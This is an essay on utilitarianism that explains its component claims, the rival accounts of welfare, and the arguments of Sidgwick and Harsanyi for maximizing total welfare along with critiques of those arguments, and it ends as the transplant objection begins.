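# The strongest arguments for and against utilitarianism as a guide to action

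## What utilitarianism claims and the parts it is made of

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories according to which people ought to do whatever makes lives go best overall, with everyone's welfare counting equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers who say "utilitarianism" without a qualifier usually mean act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more total welfare.

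Three English philosophers gave utilitarianism its classical form. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), a reformer, wanted one test for both private acts and government measures. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) described the interest of a community as the sum of its members' interests. John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), also a reformer, answered the theory's Victorian critics in *Utilitarianism* (1863), including those who thought a morality of pleasure fit only for swine. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick worked the theory out more thoroughly than anyone before him. He defined objectively right conduct as "that which will produce the greatest amount of happiness on the whole". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, the book set the agenda for most of the twentieth-century debate.

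### Five claims in one sentence

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong counts at least eleven claims within classical utilitarianism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. He points out that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Disputes about the theory are mostly about five of these claims, some stated here more broadly than in his list.

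Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are. On this view, having made a promise last week is not in itself a reason to keep it today. If breaking it is wrong, that is because of how the breach will affect people from now on. Consequentialism by itself doesn't specify what makes an outcome good. Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is still consequentialist because rightness depends only on consequences.

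Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare in it. A welfarist can value knowledge, beauty or equality only for how they improve somebody's life. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore rejected welfarism but kept much of the rest of utilitarianism, counting beauty and truth as goods alongside pleasure. Anyone who thinks it good in itself that a cruel man suffers for his crimes also rejects welfarism. A welfarist thinks his suffering is bad, though deterrence may justify it.

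Everyone's happiness also counts equally. Mill required people to be as impartial between their own happiness and that of others as a disinterested, benevolent spectator would be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* gives the example of buying one flavor of ice cream for ten people, seven of whom like chocolate and three vanilla. If they all enjoy their preferred flavor equally, a utilitarian would buy chocolate even if he were one of the three who like vanilla. Sidgwick included every being that can feel pleasure or pain, and he counted future people as much as present ones, except that the effects of our acts on them are less certain.

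The fourth claim is that outcomes should be ranked by adding up everyone's welfare, with equal weight for each person. Philosophers call this "sum-ranking". It combines equal weighting and addition, which are separate ideas because a ranking can use either one alone. For example, a father who counts his daughter's welfare double is still adding, but with unequal weights. A judge who ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, whoever that is, treats people impartially without adding their welfare.

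Addition requires a common scale. Sidgwick wrote that maximizing a sum of things that cannot be compared in quantity would be "a mathematical absurdity". The hard comparisons are those between people. If Jones wants something done and Smith wants it not done, we can learn what each prefers from their choices, but not whose preference is stronger. Rough comparisons do seem possible. Someone with a single dose of painkiller and two patients, one in mild discomfort and the other in agony, knows where it will do more good. It is much less clear whether rough comparisons are enough to weigh a great many small gains against one death.

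The last part is the requirement to choose the act that does the most good. Bentham and Mill were less strict about this than Sidgwick. For Bentham, an act conforms to utility when it tends to add more to the community's happiness than it takes away, and an act can pass that test even when a better one is available. Mill called actions right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", which suggests degrees. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that Richard Chappell co-wrote, uses a case to show an odd result of the strict version. Sophie can save nobody, 999 people at great sacrifice to herself, or 1,000 people at an even greater sacrifice. If only the best option is right, then saving 999 and saving nobody are both wrong, though the difference between those two matters far more than the one additional life. Some utilitarians therefore hold that an act is right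 if it does enough good ("satisficing"). Others drop the sharp line between right and wrong and rank acts only as better or worse (the "scalar" view).

Put together, the five claims give a short formula. Let A be the set of acts open to the agent, and let wᵢ(a) be the welfare that person i would have if the agent did a. Then:

Choose the act a in A that maximizes W(a) = w₁(a) + w₂(a) + … + wₙ(a).

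The formula gives equal weight to each person's welfare and counts nothing else. It also shows what is wrong with the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", because an act that helps most people a little and ruins a few can lower the sum.

Philosophers debate these parts separately. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, set out to criticize utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, defended welfarism as a position in its own right, describing it as utilitarianism without sum-ranking.

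### Three options and four people

Suppose a town must decide what to do with a piece of land. Ana, Ben and Cleo live in the town. Dev will exist only if the town puts homes on the land. The town can sell the land to a private builder, keep it as a park, or build public homes on it with a tax on Ana and Ben. The numbers below stand for each person's lifetime welfare, and zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

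| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Total | Average | Total minus twice the gap between best and worst off | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private homes | 12 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 14 | 4 |
| Park | 12 | 10 | 5 | – | 27 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Public homes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 7 | 28 | 7 |

An act utilitarian who maximizes total welfare chooses the private homes. Someone who maximizes average welfare chooses the park, because Dev's life, though worth living, would lower the average. A rule that subtracts from the total for inequality favors the public homes, and so does a rule that puts the worst-off person first.

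These last two rules agree here for different reasons, and a small change makes them disagree. If Ana rises from 7 to 8 in the public homes and everyone else stays the same, the total rises to 29, which a utilitarian counts as an improvement. Under the inequality-docking rule, the score is 29 minus 2, or 27, so the change counts as a loss although nobody is worse off. Under the worst-off-first rule, the change makes no difference because the lowest figure is still 7.

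The total and average rules rank the options differently only because Dev exists under some options and not others. If the park is removed, the same four people live under every option and the two rules must agree. Sidgwick noticed this and complained that many utilitarians had overlooked it. On his reading, utilitarianism maximizes the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, which is 4 × 7.5 = 30 for the private homes and 3 × 9 = 27 for the park. In his version, equality only breaks ties between options with the same total.

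The figures measure welfare rather than money. An extra hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a utilitarian has a reason to spread income more evenly. Utilitarians and egalitarians disagree only about what to do once that effect is included in the welfare figures.

### What counts as welfare

The claims so far don't specify what the numbers measure. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, treats the answer as a separate component of classical utilitarianism, alongside consequentialism and welfarism. Most writers divide the possible answers into three kinds, following Derek Parfit (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his division in order to challenge it.

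Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more happiness than suffering. All three classical utilitarians were hedonists, though Mill added that some pleasures are better in kind than others, as judged by people who know both. The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you the feeling of having friendship, love and Olympic medals while you had none of them. If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing to plug in would be irrational, and most people do not think it is. One hedonist reply, from Fred Feldman, is that you can be pleased *that* something is so only if it is so. A mother in the machine cannot be pleased in this way that her daughter got good grades if there are no grades. The reply works, but it makes the measure of a person's happiness depend on facts outside their experience, and hedonism originally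 appealed to people partly because it did not need such facts.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well when the person gets what he or she wants. Someone who wants real friends does not get them from Nozick's experience machine, so that case does not count against the theory. Bad or mistaken desires are harder for it to handle. For example, a man may want to drink a glass of acid because he thinks it is beer. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only the desires people would have if they were well informed, but that does not obviously deal with a man who knows all the facts and still wants to spend his life learning to write as small as possible.

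Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. This view fits many ordinary judgments about good lives, but its proponents must weigh several goods against each other before they can add up well-being.

The choice among the three accounts of welfare matters more to some objections than to others. It makes little difference to the complaints that utilitarians would kill one person to save five or that they ask too much of the well-off, because five lives normally contain more welfare than one on any of the accounts. It matters more to whether many mild headaches can outweigh a death. Mill allowed that people may refuse to trade a higher pleasure for any quantity of a lower one. A utilitarian who builds on that can deny that the headaches outweigh the death, but must give up simply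 adding up welfare. The choice also affects objections about integrity, since a hedonist counts a person's life's work through the feelings it brings, while a desire theorist can count its success directly. It matters in population ethics too, where much depends on lives barely worth living, because one first has to know what makes a life worth living.

### Which consequences, and what to do with them

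The word "produce" in the definition could refer to an act's actual consequences or its expected ones. Imagine that Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Her act was wrong if acts are judged by their actual consequences. Some utilitarians accept this and add that she is blameless. Others judge acts by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, and a 50% chance of saving 150 has an expected value of 75, so on this view one should choose the 10% chance.

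A reckless act can also turn out to be the best one. In a case from *Types of Utilitarianism*, a doctor treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a drug that has a 1% chance of curing her and will otherwise kill her, and it cures her. Many philosophers now say that "right" has two useful senses, one for what a fully informed observer would want done and one for what it makes sense to do on the evidence. That seems correct, and the second sense matters more for a theory meant to guide action, because nobody can act on facts they have no way of knowing.

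Rule utilitarians apply the test to rules rather than to individual acts. They hold that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare. Richard Brandt introduced the labels "act" and "rule" in the late 1950s. Scholars still argue about which kind of utilitarian Mill was, though he did write that the reason to abstain from some acts is that they would do harm if generally practised, even where a single act might do good.

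Nearly all act utilitarians accept that the criterion of rightness need not serve as a decision procedure, a view that is easy to confuse with rule utilitarianism. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it when deciding, while a decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide. Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of a golfer, whose ball obeys the laws of physics even though he doesn't calculate any forces before he swings. Bentham set out a procedure for summing each person's pleasures and pains, taking into account their intensity, duration, certainty and other features, but said nobody should expect to follow it before every moral judgment. Sidgwick agreed that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end people consciously aim at.

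If a lie does more good than the truth would have, even though the person telling it had every reason to be honest, a rule utilitarian calls it wrong if the best rules forbid it. An act utilitarian who judges by actual consequences calls it right, but still advises people in that position not to trust their own calculations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links expected consequences with decision procedures and actual consequences with the criterion of rightness, but the two distinctions are separate. One can hold that expected welfare makes acts right and still think that people who try to estimate it before every act will do worse than people who keep their promises out of habit.

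Most of the standard objections apply to fairly specific parts of utilitarianism, but some can be answered by changing the theory in more than one way. Someone who finds it too demanding, for instance, could give up either the equal weights or the duty to maximize, and would end up with a different morality in each case.

| Claim | Objection that targets it | A view that drops it and can keep much of the rest |
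|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter | Killing one innocent person to save several comes out right | Promote welfare, but never by certain kinds of act |
| Only welfare makes outcomes good | Knowledge, desert or equality seem to matter in themselves | Moore's longer list of goods |
| Everyone counts equally | Friends, family and one's own projects get no special weight | Extra weight for those close to the agent |
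| Welfare is added up | Enough trivial benefits, or enough barely good lives, can outweigh anything | Worst-off-first or average rules |
| The agent must choose the maximum | Morality demands too much sacrifice | Satisficing or scalar views |

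## From impartiality and rational choice to maximizing total welfare

Sidgwick and the economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000) gave the two best-known arguments for utilitarianism. Sidgwick started from moral principles that he thought self-evident. Harsanyi started from principles of rational choice under uncertainty and used them to defend sum-ranking, the view that outcomes should be ranked by their total welfare, which earlier utilitarians had hardly argued for. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) say in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and the Oxford philosopher Richard Hare all took it for granted that we should add welfare up.

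### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick held that a moral axiom must be clear and precise, really self-evident, consistent with other truths and accepted by experts. He examined the ordinary rules of morality and concluded that none met all four conditions. For example, people agree that we should keep our promises, but they disagree about promises that were obtained by fraud or have become ruinous to keep. He thought such rules were good enough for everyday guidance but too vague and full of exceptions to be axioms.

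He did accept a few more abstract principles. One is that a person should care about the later parts of his life as much as about the present. Two others lead toward utilitarianism:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than the equal good of anyone else.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not only at some part of it.
3. So each of us ought to care about anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

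Sidgwick supported this with an analogy. A prudent person works out the good of his life as a whole by putting together the goods of its different moments, without favoring any moment because of its date. In the same way, he thought, we arrive at the idea of universal good by putting together the goods of different people. Mill had tried to do without such a principle, arguing that since each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is "a good to the aggregate of all persons". Sidgwick replied that if everyone desires his own happiness, it doesn't follow that anyone desires everybody's. Mill needed an axiom of benevolence to get from one to the other.

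The axioms are far from enough to establish utilitarianism. They do not specify what is good, so Sidgwick argued separately for happiness by asking readers whether things like knowledge or beauty would be worth having without the consciousness that accompanies them. The axioms also do not justify adding up different people's good, since someone who puts the worst-off person first is impartial too. And a person can aim at good generally while refusing to use certain means, such as killing.

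Sidgwick was more troubled by a different gap. An egoist who claims that his own happiness is simply good has to admit that other people's happiness is good for the same reason. But if he claims only that *he* ought to pursue his own happiness, the first premise gives him no reason to change, because he has made no claim about what is good from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick thought this position reasonable, since each of us is concerned with our own life in a way that we are not concerned with anyone else's.

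Self-interest and benevolence conflict whenever duty requires a real sacrifice. Sidgwick looked for evidence that duty never requires one. The law, public opinion and a guilty conscience all punish wrongdoing, but he concluded that even together they don't make duty and self-interest coincide completely. A God who rewarded the dutiful would make them coincide, but Sidgwick didn't think ethics could show that such a God exists. He therefore ended *The Methods of Ethics* with two principles that each seemed rational but could not both guide a person's choice. By his own standard, this meant that at least one of them was not an axiom.

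He did notice a weakness in egoism. If I may ask why I should give up a pleasure for someone else, it seems I may also ask why I should give up a pleasure today for myself in thirty years. The egoist thinks the second question has an obvious answer and the first has none. That makes egoism look less secure, but it doesn't show that reason requires complete impartiality. Many people would say we may rationally give our own lives some extra weight without ignoring everyone else's.

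### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's first argument, published in 1953, treats impartiality as choice under risk. In it, an observer must choose between two societies and has an equal chance of becoming any person in the one she chooses, with that person's circumstances and tastes. She wants her own life to go well, but she can't favor herself because she doesn't know whose life it will be. The argument uses the idea of a prospect, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

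1. One prospect is morally better than another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it, given an equal chance of being anyone.
2. A rational observer follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. She gives each outcome a number, its utility, and prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.
3. When she imagines being in someone's place, she ranks prospects by how good they are for that person.
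4. So one prospect is morally better than another if and only if it has the higher average of people's expected utilities.

If the same people exist either way, the option with the highest average welfare also has the highest total. In the town's choice, private homes give four people welfare of 12, 9, 5 and 4, while public homes give each of them 7. If the observer's utility is just welfare, private homes are worth 7.5 to her and public homes are worth 7, so she chooses private homes, as a utilitarian would.

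*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that this gives everyone equal weight "without any additional ethical postulates". The equal chances account for most of this equal weighting, but the observer also has to decide how living as Ana compares with living as Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the observer's utility for each outcome in Ana's life is Ana's own utility multiplied by one constant, plus another. Those constants depend on where the observer places the best and worst of Ana's possible lives on her own scale, so she has to make comparisons between people before she can take an average.

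John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but came to a different conclusion. He asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their class, their talents or what they want from life. His choosers think of themselves as representatives of social positions, and they are not allowed to assign probabilities to ending up in any of them. They follow the "maximin" rule, picking the option whose worst result is best, so in the town they would choose the public homes.

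Rawls defended such caution on the grounds that the choosers have no evidence about their chances, they cannot undo the choice, and some societies contain positions that nobody could accept. He also thought that utilitarians take a way of choosing that suits one person and apply it to a whole society, and so overlook the separateness of persons. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is a terrible rule. In his example, a New Yorker can have a dull, badly paid job at home or a wonderful one in Chicago that he must fly to. Under maximin, he must take the dull job because the plane might crash. Rawls answered that he meant the rule for society's basic institutions, not for decisions like that one.

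Harsanyi seems right about maximin. Rawls's complaint about missing evidence doesn't really undermine Harsanyi's argument, because the equal chances represent equal concern for everyone rather than estimate anything. The harder problem is how much the observer should dislike risk. If her utility is the logarithm of welfare, so that each extra unit matters less to her than the last, she prefers the public homes by 1.95 to 1.92 while still following expected utility theory. The more she dislikes risks to her welfare, the closer her choices come to Rawls's. Harsanyi's argument leads to total welfare only if she is neutral about such risks.

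### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a second argument that needs no imaginary observer. He wrote about people's preferences, but many philosophers now follow John Broome in writing about what is better for each person:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
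2. The moral ranking of prospects satisfies those axioms too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better ("ex ante Pareto").
4. So the moral ranking goes by the expected value of W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where uᵢ is person i's utility, each weight aᵢ is positive and b is a constant.

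Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. *Completeness* means that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. *Transitivity* means that if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. *Independence* means that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. If tea is better for Ana than coffee, then a coin toss between tea and nothing is better for her than a coin toss between coffee and nothing. *Continuity* means that if P is better than Q, and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q and some other gamble between them is worse. This rules out, for instance, a disaster so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Some philosophers reject continuity because of what expected value implies about tiny probabilities.

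Given these axioms, we can measure utility with gambles. We assign Ana's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. If a cottage is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the cottage has a utility of 0.7. As with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences in utility are fixed.

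Ex ante Pareto connects these personal scales to morality. "Ex ante" means "beforehand", and the principle concerns people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Harsanyi thought of it as a form of individualism. If a policy improves everyone's prospects, he could see no reason to reject it except some interest of the state or of culture that is not any person's interest. Caspar Hare has since used the principle, in a case about people shut in suitcases, to argue against moral constraints.

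Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that uses very little mathematics. In the two-person version, Ana's and Ben's utilities are each measured from 0 to 1, and V(x, y) is the moral utility of an outcome in which Ana has x and Ben has y. V is scaled so that V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

- Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives (x, y) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (x, 0) and tails gives (0, y). Either way, Ana has a 50% chance of x and Ben has a 50% chance of y, and each otherwise gets 0. By ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good, so ½V(x, y) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y). Since V(0, 0) is 0, it follows that V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y).
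- Now keep Ben at 0. By the way we built Ana's scale, x for certain is exactly as good for her as a chance x of getting 1 and otherwise 0. Ben is unaffected, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good morally, and V(x, 0) = x × V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, y) = y × V(0, 1).
- Write a for V(1, 0) and c for V(0, 1). Then V(x, y) = ax + cy.

The addition of utilities comes from the first step. By ex ante Pareto, a coin flip that benefits both Ana and Ben on heads and neither on tails is as good as one that benefits Ana on heads and Ben on tails, and expected utility adds up the value of the two sides of the coin. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it, but Border (1985) proved the result without it in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*.

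Nothing so far makes a equal to c. Each scale runs from one person's worst outcome to their best. If Ben's best outcome is a wonderful life and Ana's is a slightly less painful one, counting a full step on both scales equally would give Ben's gain too little weight. To get equal weights, we must be able to compare levels of welfare between people, and we need a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Once we measure Ana and Ben on a common scale, (1, 0) and (0, 1) must then be equally good, so a = c. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, agrees with Harsanyi's critics that without a further premise of this kind, Harsanyi had defended at most a "weighted" utilitarianism, in which some people might count for more than others.

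### Equal outcomes and fair chances

These modest-looking premises have consequences that many people reject. Here are three prospects for Ana and Ben, on a common scale with equal weights.

| Prospect | Heads (Ana, Ben) | Tails (Ana, Ben) | Ana's chance of 1 | Ben's chance of 1 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Z | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

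X and Y are equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Egalitarians disagree, because Ana and Ben are certain to end up equal under X, while one of them is certain to end up worse off under Y. This is the same comparison as in the first step of the proof, so anyone who prefers X rejects the argument at the step that introduces addition.

A defender of ex ante Pareto will ask who benefits from choosing X. If equality is worth something in itself, the egalitarian would still prefer X even if we made Y slightly better, so that Ana and Ben both had better prospects under Y. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that looking only at prospects leaves out something we know. Suppose we can give Ana and Ben 5 each, or toss a coin that gives 11 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each has an expected utility of 5.5 from the toss, so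 by ex ante Pareto we should toss the coin. But an egalitarian might think that 5 each is better than 11 for one and 0 for the other, whoever gets the 11. She knows that however the coin lands, she will think 5 each would have been better, so it seems odd to toss it.

A utilitarian isn't in this position, because he already thinks 11 and 0 is better than 5 and 5. The example therefore won't move someone who doesn't already care about equality. But it does show that ex ante Pareto, though it sounds harmless, isn't a neutral starting point for argument between utilitarians and egalitarians, because someone who values equal outcomes in themselves has good reason to reject it.

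In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise, independence. Suppose there is one kidney and two patients, Ana and Ben, who need it equally. Diamond thought it better to toss a coin (Y) than to give the kidney to Ana (Z), because the coin gives Ben a fair chance. Harsanyi's premises imply that the two are equally good. By impartiality, (0, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 0), and by independence, replacing one with the other on tails cannot change the value of the whole prospect. Diamond concluded that independence may be a sensible requirement on one person's choices but not on society's.

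The coin toss appeals to us partly because it has welfare benefits that the table leaves out. Ben may feel less resentful, and a hospital that tosses coins is harder to corrupt. We could also describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, so perhaps the two (1, 0) outcomes are not the same and independence doesn't apply to them. But if unfairness makes Ben's life go worse, the utilities should already include it, and if it doesn't, something other than welfare matters. Diamond's view also has an awkward consequence. If the coin lands heads, giving Ana the kidney is a certainty again, so it seems that we ought to toss a second time, and then a third. Diamond's defenders can say that Ben has already had his chance. That is sensible, but it means that the value of an outcome depends partly on what might have happened instead, which a utilitarian denies.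 Someone who cares about both equal outcomes and fair chances will rank X above Y and Y above Z, but Harsanyi's formula gives all three the same score.

### Whether utility is welfare

Amartya Sen raised an objection that applies even if every premise of Harsanyi's theorem is true, and the economist John Weymark later developed it. The theorem concerns utilities, which are numbers built from how good various gambles are for a person, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare. Utility and welfare must rank outcomes for Ana in the same order, but Harsanyi gave no reason to think that utility also measures *how much* better one outcome is for her than another.

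The difference matters when benefits to different people conflict. Suppose that utility is the square root of welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has 0, their utilities add up to only about 3.16, though total welfare is still 10. Someone who ranks outcomes by the sum of these utilities is a prioritarian, someone who gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is.

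To rule this out, Harsanyi needs another premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis: one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives her at least as much expected welfare. It implies that a 50% chance of doubling your lifetime welfare, with a 50% chance of losing all of it, is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Most people would think this a bad gamble. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defense. Given impartiality, Harsanyi's premises imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everybody, and if there must be a single correct attitude, risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary. This gives the hypothesis some support, but a moderate dislike of risk could also be correct for everybody.

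Even without Bernoulli's hypothesis, Harsanyi's theorem is still important because it connects how we should treat risks to one person's welfare with how we should distribute welfare between people, which are usually treated as separate questions. If it is right to be cautious about such risks, it is right to give priority to the worse off to the same degree, and if it is right to be neutral about the risks, it is right to be neutral about distribution too. A prioritarian who thinks that each person should simply maximize her own expected welfare therefore has to give up one of the theorem's premises, usually ex ante Pareto.

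Harsanyi never accepted Sen's point. He wrote that anyone who maximized the sum of people's utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare was conducting an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed the point but was right not to worry about it. On her view, words like "welfare" and "well-being" did not refer to an exact quantity before decision theory. Utilitarians knew what it meant for one life to go better than another, but their use of the words did not settle whether one gain was twice as large as another. She compares this to cube-shaped packages. We can easily tell which of two is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If welfare was imprecise in the same way, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a measure and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that measure.

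Other ways of measuring welfare have their own problems. A hedonist could count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, but this assumes that each difference is worth the same, which implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. Adding up the value of separate ingredients of a life, such as health and education, works only if the value of each doesn't depend on the others.

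A third method is to rank changes directly, by asking whether moving from one outcome to a second would be a bigger improvement than moving from a third to a fourth. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proved that if society respects people's rankings of both changes and gambles, then under fairly mild technical conditions the two corresponding measures of utility must coincide for every person. Hosoya finds this suspicious because the two measures seem unrelated. If a few harmless-looking axioms force them to coincide, at least one axiom must be much stronger than it looks, and he concludes that it is one of Harsanyi's. One could instead take the result as support for Harsanyi, since his utilities would then measure the size of improvements. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) draw a conclusion more favorable to Harsanyi from a similar approach. They start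 with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk, suppose that it can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, and use this connection to defend a utilitarian reading of the theorem against Sen.

Greaves's reply works best for people who think that welfare has no natural unit. It helps Bentham and Sidgwick much less, because they believed that pleasures have real intensities that don't depend on how anyone chooses between gambles. If they were right, whether utility rises in proportion to pleasure is a factual question that a definition cannot settle. If Greaves is right, the disagreement between utilitarians and many prioritarians is partly about how to measure welfare. That makes Harsanyi's conclusion easier to defend, but also weaker than the claim the classical utilitarians thought they were making.

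### Weaker premises and approximate results

Harsanyi also endorsed a third argument, which Marcus Fleming first proved in 1952 and which doesn't involve probability. Its main premise is separability: if two outcomes differ only in how they affect certain people, then which is better doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. Given at least three people and some technical conditions, separability implies that we can rank outcomes by adding up one number for each person. Separability appeals to anyone who thinks that a choice affecting only Ana and Ben shouldn't depend on how people fared in ancient Egypt. Egalitarians reject it, since how Ana's gain affects inequality depends on how well off everyone else is. Prioritarians can accept it, so this argument also leaves open whether the numbers are welfare.

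More recent authors have tried to weaken the assumptions about risk. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) assume none of the expected utility axioms and rely on three other assumptions. First, if every person has the same prospect under two options, the options are equally good. Second, if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the moral ranking agrees with the ranking for a single person. Third, it makes no difference who occupies which position, even within one branch of a gamble. Together, these imply that we should compare options as if we had an equal chance of being each person affected, which was Harsanyi's starting point in 1953.

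Neither the egalitarian nor Diamond will be satisfied, because X and Y are equal by the first of these axioms, and Y and Z are equal by the third. But the result separates two parts of Harsanyi's case. Impartiality and attention to people's prospects lead to the equal-chance test, and expected utility theory then turns the test into a sum. Someone who rejects expected utility theory for individuals can accept all three axioms and still rank outcomes in a way that favors equality.

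Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the same people exist whatever we do. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) drop that assumption and argue from principles of dominance for maximizing expected total welfare. The basic idea is that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of welfare and a better chance of reaching some level. They apply this idea without having to compare existence with non-existence.

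An example shows why averaging has trouble here. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads, Ben will be the only person who ever lives, and on tails, nine others will live too, each with a welfare of 3. The first option gives Ben 5 on heads and 3 on tails. The second gives him 3 on heads and 6 on tails. The second is better for Ben, who has a 50% chance of 3 either way and otherwise gets 6 instead of 5, and the other nine are unaffected. It also has the higher expected total, by 18 to 17.5. But the first has the higher expected average, by 4 to 3.15, because Ben's welfare has full weight in the average when he is alone and only a tenth of the weight when he is not. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber acknowledge that an egalitarian might accept a worse prospect for someone like Ben to make sure that everyone ends up equal, as the first option does. So equality remains the main reason for rejecting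 the premises, even in this more general setting.

Real rankings may satisfy Harsanyi's premises only roughly. Suppose a planner sometimes ranks an option below another that is no better for anyone, but never by more than ε on her own scale. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) proved that her scores then lie within ε/2 of a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. For example, a mild egalitarian might score each outcome by the total minus 0.2 times the gap between Ana and Ben. She gives 2 to (1, 1), 0 to (0, 0) and 0.8 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Her expected score is 1 for X and 0.8 for Y, so she departs from ex ante Pareto by 0.2. Subtracting 0.1 from the plain total gives 1.9, −0.1 and 0.9, all within 0.1 of her scores.

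People who care a little about equality will therefore rank most options much as a utilitarian does, but people who care about it a lot may not. The result allows departures only from ex ante Pareto. It still requires the planner and everyone else to follow expected utility theory exactly, so it does not apply to Diamond, who rejects the independence axiom.

Other work changes the inputs to Harsanyi's theorem. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, allow for people who cannot compare some prospects. Each person has a set of utility functions and considers one prospect at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. The social ranking still uses weighted sums of utilities, but the planner must sometimes withhold judgment too. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional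 Welfare Analysis*, combine people's choices instead of their preferences. Their planner must choose A more often than B whenever everyone would. This gives economists a basis for judging a price change by its value to the median person, although ranking policies by the median violates Harsanyi's version of the Pareto principle.

These results all concern which outcomes or prospects are better. To get from Harsanyi's ranking to act utilitarianism, we also need consequentialism and the requirement to maximize.

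## Harming one person to help several others

Someone can accept that more total welfare makes an outcome better and still deny that we may always bring about the better outcome, usually because some ways of doing good are unjust. Critics of utilitarianism have mostly used two cases to make this argument.

In one case, a surgeon has five patients who will soon die without transplants. Two need a kidney each, and the others need a heart, a liver and lungs. A healthy man who comes in for a check-up is a match for all five. If the surgeon secretly kills him and uses his organs, one person dies instead of five.

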